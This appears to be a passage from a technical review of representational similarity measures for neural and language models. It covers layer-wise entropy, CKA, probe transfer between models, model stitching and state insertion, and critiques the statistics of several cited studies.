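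Later studies found the best layer closer to the end. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores rise until the middle layers, fall, and then recover, usually peaking in the last few layers. In *ReverseEOL* (2026), which used prompts to get embeddings from three 7-billion-parameter models, the second-to-last layer was the best or close to it on sentence similarity. In all three studies, the final layer was often not the best, so an earlier layer of a base model can differ from the final one because it is better. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists proposed reasons, including that final layers compress examples of the same class towards a single point.

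Skean and colleagues tried to explain their result with seven measures, and argue that all seven are connected through one quantity, the entropy

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is one direction's share of the total squared length of the vectors. If four directions have equal shares, S is 1.39. If one direction has everything, S is 0. The researchers computed this over the tokens of a text and found a dip in the middle layers of Pythia, which they interpret as the model filtering out unneeded detail.

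The same dip could occur if the first token's state is much longer than the others. Suppose a text has 20 tokens whose states are at right angles to each other. If all the states have the same length, S is 3.0, but if one is 100 times as long as the others, S is 0.02. Pythia is one of the models in which a few directions dominate the middle layers, so the measurement is worth repeating without the first token.

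The measure that best tracked task performance also varied between models. For Pythia-410M it was DiME, which compares how well two altered copies of the same text match with how well random pairs match. For BERT, the best measures were entropy over whole texts and LiDAR, which measures how tightly altered copies of a text cluster.

All the measures were strongly associated with performance across Pythia's layers. This is weaker evidence than it appears because neighbouring layers are similar, so 24 layers provide far fewer than 24 independent observations. Many smooth curves that peak or dip in the middle would also show a similar association.

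### Agreement between layer curves

Different measures may still give the same curve over a model's layers. Pasad's (2025) thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, tests this by comparing each layer of six speech models with labels for speech sounds, words and meaning. It uses variants of CCA, CKA, Procrustes, mutual information and a linear classifier, and correlates the resulting curves with each other.

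How well the measures agreed depended on the model and the property:

| Model and property | Agreement between curves |
|---|---|
| data2vec-Base, speech sounds | Two groups: CCA and the classifier have two peaks, while CKA, Procrustes and mutual information have one |
| wav2vec 2.0-Base, words | Nearly all agree |
| HuBERT-Large, meaning | All agree except Procrustes, which stays near zero |

A researcher who tested only wav2vec 2.0 on words would conclude that one measure is enough, but testing data2vec on speech sounds would lead to the opposite conclusion.

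Pasad also compared the curves with performance on four tasks, such as speech recognition. PWCCA and the classifier tracked performance better than CKA and mutual information did. PWCCA was among the worst measures on most tests in the ReSi benchmark, but ReSi compares models with each other, while Pasad compares them with labels. A measure that ignores the size of each direction is useful for finding out whether a layer contains a particular kind of information at all.

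Measures can be redundant even when their formulas have little in common. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tracked two measures across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The first was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, which researchers estimate from the distances between nearest neighbours. The second was the entropy of the variance over all the examples. Although the first measure is local and the second is global, both rose in the early layers and fell later, following very similar curves.

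Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't increase from layer to layer in networks of this kind. The rising estimates must therefore reflect something else, probably how evenly the variance is spread over directions. So a second measure can produce the same curve as the first without confirming the interpretation of that curve.

### Testing whether a second measure adds anything

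Jiang and colleagues describe their three families of measures as complementary, and their scatter plots partly support this. For example, encoders and decoders with similar speeds have very different graph agreement. But the study doesn't test whether the three scores together predict performance better than subspace distance alone.

That depends on how strongly the scores correlate with each other. If two scores have correlations a and b with performance, and r with each other, the best weighted combination has a correlation R with performance, where

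R² = (a² + b² − 2abr) / (1 − r²)

With correlations of 0.64 for subspace distance and 0.58 for neighbour retention, the combined correlation R is 0.76 if the two scores correlate with each other at 0.3. If they correlate at 0.9, R stays at 0.64 and the second score adds nothing. Since R can't fall when a score is added, the researcher should fit the weights on some model families and test them on others. Otherwise, a small panel will make almost any extra measure look useful.

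Two measures are redundant if one nearly determines the other, as mean speed does with mean curvature. Researchers can check this first, without new data. They can then correlate the measures across models, after accounting for size, depth, rank and pooling. Correlating layer curves is also useful, but researchers should first subtract the average curve over all models so that a shared rise towards the end doesn't count as agreement.

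A second measure is complementary if it still improves predictions on new model families after these checks, or if it helps answer a different question. Graph agreement was the weakest of the three scores for choosing embedders but the best for removing larger numbers of layers, so it is useful in a study with both aims. A study that only ranks embedders may do just as well with subspace distance, or perhaps with the rank of the final layer.

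## Testing whether similarity predicts behaviour

A hidden state affects a model's output only through the layers that follow it. Two models can therefore have similar hidden states and use them differently, or have different hidden states and give the same answers.

A two-layer linear network shows that hidden states and outputs can vary independently. The network turns an input x into a hidden state h = W₁x, then into an output y = W₂h. Changing only W₂ gives a second network with identical hidden states and different outputs. Multiplying one row of W₁ by 10 and dividing the matching column of W₂ by 10 stretches the hidden states but leaves every output the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this dissociation mathematically in two-layer linear networks and simulates it in nonlinear ones. Something similar may explain why two models in Jeong's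 study had similar emotion geometry but reacted in opposite ways to pressure from users.

Braun and colleagues also find that networks have much less of this freedom if they must withstand noise in their weights. The example suggests a reason, since if W₁ shrinks a dimension tenfold, W₂ has to enlarge it tenfold, along with any error in it. Real networks may therefore be more alike than the algebra requires, so experiments are needed to determine how well similarity predicts behaviour.

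### Correlations with behaviour

Some early evidence comes from image models. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 of them on 20 datasets in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They trained a linear classifier on each model's hidden states and measured how closely the classifiers agreed, for example on which images they misclassified. They then correlated this agreement with the models' similarity scores.

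| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear prediction did poorly because it is flexible enough to predict an untrained network's hidden states from a trained network's. Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks far better. The classifiers' behaviour also differed clearly between these two groups, so part of the 0.70 may come from that difference rather than from differences among trained models.

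*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* relates CKA between language models to how they behave together. The 23 models played four games that reward cooperation, such as guessing a partner's secret word from a one-word hint. They also did four creative tasks, such as writing a haiku after pooling ideas. The analysis uses a mixed-effects model to control for each language model's general performance. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. On the creative tasks, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses, with no consistent change in quality.

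CKA still predicted the outcomes after controls for model family, tokenizer, size difference and whether a model was playing with itself, and, separately, after a control for the gap in MMLU scores. In one game, where players try to name two-thirds of the average of both players' numbers, the effect disappeared after a control for how much the two models' choices differed.

This is good evidence that CKA is informative about behaviour, but it doesn't show that similar hidden states cause cooperation. Training on much the same text might give two models similar states and also help them interpret each other's hints correctly, and nobody can directly measure how much their training text overlaps. The link between similarity and cooperation was strongest in the first third of the layers, which fits with the models processing words and basic meanings in similar ways.

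### Carrying a probe to another model

The weakest functional check is to train a probe on model A and use it on model B. A linear probe gives each hidden state the score w · h. If a linear map M, fitted on texts that both models have read, turns B's states into approximations of A's, then

w · h_A ≈ w · (M h_B + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_B + constant

So Mᵀw is the probe to use in B. A steering direction is a change to the hidden state, so transferring it requires a map fitted from A to B instead.

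Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels, so the maps could not learn the concepts during fitting. On texts about the concepts, the maps explained only 13 to 47% of the variance in the target model's hidden states, yet the probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. A probe can work with a poor map because it needs the map to preserve only one direction.

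These percentages also make the transfer look better than it is. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. If AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.90, the probe keeps 85% of its advantage over chance, but if both groups of scores are normally distributed, the distance between them shrinks to 68% of its original size. The probes kept 65 to 79% of this distance. Steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect.

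In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid fitting a map. They join each text's hidden states from all layers into one long vector, then describe the text by its angles to 300 or 600 shared anchor texts. Every model then has the same columns, one per anchor. With no labels from the target model, probes kept on average between 85 and 99% of their above-chance performance on trivia, safety and mathematics tasks.

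Transfer failed completely in some cases, which the averages don't show. A probe trained on other models to predict whether a mathematics solution will be correct had an AUROC of about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, where chance is 0.50. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.78, so the model's representations contained information about correctness that the transferred probe missed. Trivia probes transferred well to the same model.

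On one trivia task, every probe transferred from other models to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on the task. The probes were meant to predict the correct option, which in an accurate model is nearly always the option the model is about to choose. They may therefore have learned to detect the model's choice, which is a poor guide to the correct option when the model is often wrong.

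Results are weaker in informal experiments on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. With a map fitted on 10,000 general texts, a topic classifier transferred between two Llama models reached 97% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for one trained directly on the target model. Classifiers transferred between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 71% accuracy for topic, 64% for toxicity and about 50%, or chance, for sentiment.

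Model size may not be the reason. Only one pair of models came from different families, and the experiments measured accuracy, which depends on the classifier's decision threshold. If the map shifts all the scores by a constant, accuracy can drop to chance while AUROC stays the same.

### Information that a model may not use

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Usama and Chang tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* with 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took 200 problems from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For every problem, they recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token at each layer and whether the model answered correctly. Most of the analyses use the 14 smaller models.

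Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict that model's own correctness, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the directions the probe relied on from the model's hidden states. This changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

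The 1.5% is very uncertain because only five problems were solved by all 14 models. That gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one answer. The larger test is less uncertain, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models. But a probe for correctness might only detect that a problem is easy, and a model can solve an easy problem without using the information that it is easy. A better test would remove directions that carry information the model needs for its answer, and compare the effect with removing the same number of random directions.

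Usama and Chang also split each model's layers where a correctness probe first beats chance. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret the drop as a sign that models process problems similarly but answer them differently. But elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

In their most direct comparison with behaviour, CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). High similarity on a set of problems therefore did not indicate that the models would agree. However, the two sets contain different problems in different numbers, and both differences can affect CKA, particularly in small samples.

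### Joining parts of two models

Model stitching tests whether one model's later layers can use another model's hidden states. The joined model computes

g_late( φ( f_early(x) ) )

where f_early is the first part of model f, g_late is the last part of model g, and φ is a small connecting layer. Usually only φ is trained. If the joined model does nearly as well as g, the states of f contain what g_late needs, in a form that φ can convert.

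Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, stitched small language models that used different activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside the feed-forward layers. Some used GeLU, a common choice, and others used SoLU, which is meant to make neurons easier to interpret. Feeding a GeLU model's states into a SoLU model raised the prediction error less than the reverse. CKA can't show this asymmetry because it gives the same score in both directions. Brown and colleagues also stitched each model to itself. A perfect φ would then change nothing, so any extra error shows how hard φ is to train.

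In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues used copies of BERT that did equally well on an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another. Some copies relied on a shortcut, the number of words the two sentences share. The researchers took the ten copies that did best and the ten that did worst on a test designed to defeat the shortcut, and joined them in pairs without a connecting layer. Joining them in the early layers barely reduced accuracy. After about three-quarters of the layers, joining copies from different groups greatly reduced accuracy, while joining copies from the same group did not. CKA separated the two groups in the same layers. Both methods detected a difference in behaviour using only ordinary test data.

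Stitching with a trained φ can succeed even when two layers represent their inputs differently. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) found that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of another, although these layers are unlikely to represent images in the same way. By a late layer, the first network has mostly classified the image, for example as a dog. φ then only needs to produce a state that the second network will label "dog", even if no real image would produce that state.

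*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes two ways to fit φ. Task loss matching trains φ to make the joined model's output correct, while direct matching fits φ to the hidden states that g normally produces. Direct matching is safer for measuring similarity because it doesn't train φ on the task, so φ can't learn to solve it.

A correct output can hide important differences between networks. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that can be stitched together even though they use different visual cues to solve the same task. These networks would behave differently on images where the cues conflict.

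There is also a theoretical argument for similarity scores. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based, to derive an upper limit on the error after stitching. Strong alignment can therefore be a reason to expect stitching to work, but successful stitching doesn't imply strong alignment.

### Inserting a mapped state

The strongest of the three checks replaces one of the target model's hidden states, while the model is running, with a state mapped from the source model. If the output changes as expected from the source state, the target has used some of that state's content.

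Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, did this with models that had each learned only one language. They fitted a single rotation on pairs of translated sentences. They then gave a German model a prompt about a country's capital and inserted a rotated state from an English model that had read about a different country. The German model's prediction usually changed to the English model's answer. The success rate approached that of insertions within one model, and the result held for five target languages.

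Using a rotation makes this more convincing, because a rotation can't stretch or discard anything to make the states fit. More flexible maps reproduced the target's states more accurately but were worse at matching each sentence to its translation. However, the main models shared an architecture, which probably made the task easier.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared similarity scores, learned maps and insertion on a more varied set of four models. The similarity scores were misleading. In the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, CKA was 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models and 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained versions. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low scores to outlier dimensions.

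Both results may be close to chance. The comparison used 24 pairs of concepts, or at most 48 inputs. The formulas given earlier imply that unrelated representations of these widths would score about 0.94 if their variance were evenly spread, and about 0.02 if one dimension dominated.

Neighbour overlap was higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06), as expected. But in Usama and Chang's study, neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models, at 0.59 compared with 0.44 for trained ones.

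Cárdenas Piepereit then trained a small neural network to map one model's states to another's. For each of 20 new questions, the test was whether the mapped state was closest to the target model's own state for that question. Chance was 5%. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the map scored exactly 5%, even though neighbour overlap for this pair was well above its untrained control. The other three pairs did much better, and went on to the insertion test:

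| Source and target | Right state retrieved | Output matched the question | Output matched it after a wrong insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

In the insertion test, the target model received only the prompt "Answer:", with the last token's state replaced by the mapped state, and generated 25 tokens. The output counted as a match if its averaged hidden states were closer to the source question than to any of the other 19 questions. In the control, the inserted state came from a different question.

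Insertion therefore worked as predicted for only one pair, and the evidence for that pair is weak. The 23.3% is seven successes in 30 trials, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. The 30 trials were ten questions repeated three times, so they are not independent, and the seven successes could come from as few as three questions. If each question were counted once, the p-value before correction would be between 0.016 and 0.25.

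The matching outputs were also not correct answers. After a state for "What is the square of 9?" was inserted, Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. The inserted state seems to have conveyed at most a general topic.

The failures with Mistral are hard to interpret as well. The experiment lacked a control that inserted Mistral's own state for each question, so we don't know whether any single state at that position could have produced a match. The problem could therefore lie in the map, the layer, the 4-bit precision or the insertion method. The result still shows that retrieving the right state half the time doesn't guarantee that inserting it will work.

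### Which check fits which claim

The right check depends on what the researcher wants to claim, and each check needs its own control.

| Claim | Check | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The models arrange these inputs alike | Similarity score | Shuffled inputs and untrained models |
| A probe from A will work on B | Apply that probe to labelled examples from B | A probe trained on B |
| B's later layers can use A's states | Stitching, with φ fitted to B's own states | B stitched to itself |
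| A particular state has the same effect in B | Insert the mapped state | A state from another input, and B's own state |
| A steering direction from A will work on B | Steer B with it | B's own direction, and a random one |
| The models will give the same answers | Compare their answers | The agreement expected from their accuracy alone |

Passing one of these checks supports only the claim in its row. Someone who wants to reuse a safety monitor on a new model needs the second check but doesn't need stitching. They also need some labelled examples from that model, because without them nobody could have detected the failure on GPT-OSS-20B.

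A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the map may be poorly fitted. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction, for example, transferred fully or hardly at all depending on the texts used to fit the map. Before concluding that two models differ, a researcher should refit the map on texts like those in the test and check how well it predicts held-out hidden states.

None of these checks alone shows that two models compute an answer in the same way. To show that, a researcher would need to make matching changes at several layers in both models and test whether their outputs change in similar ways. The test would need to include inputs where a shortcut and the intended method give different answers.
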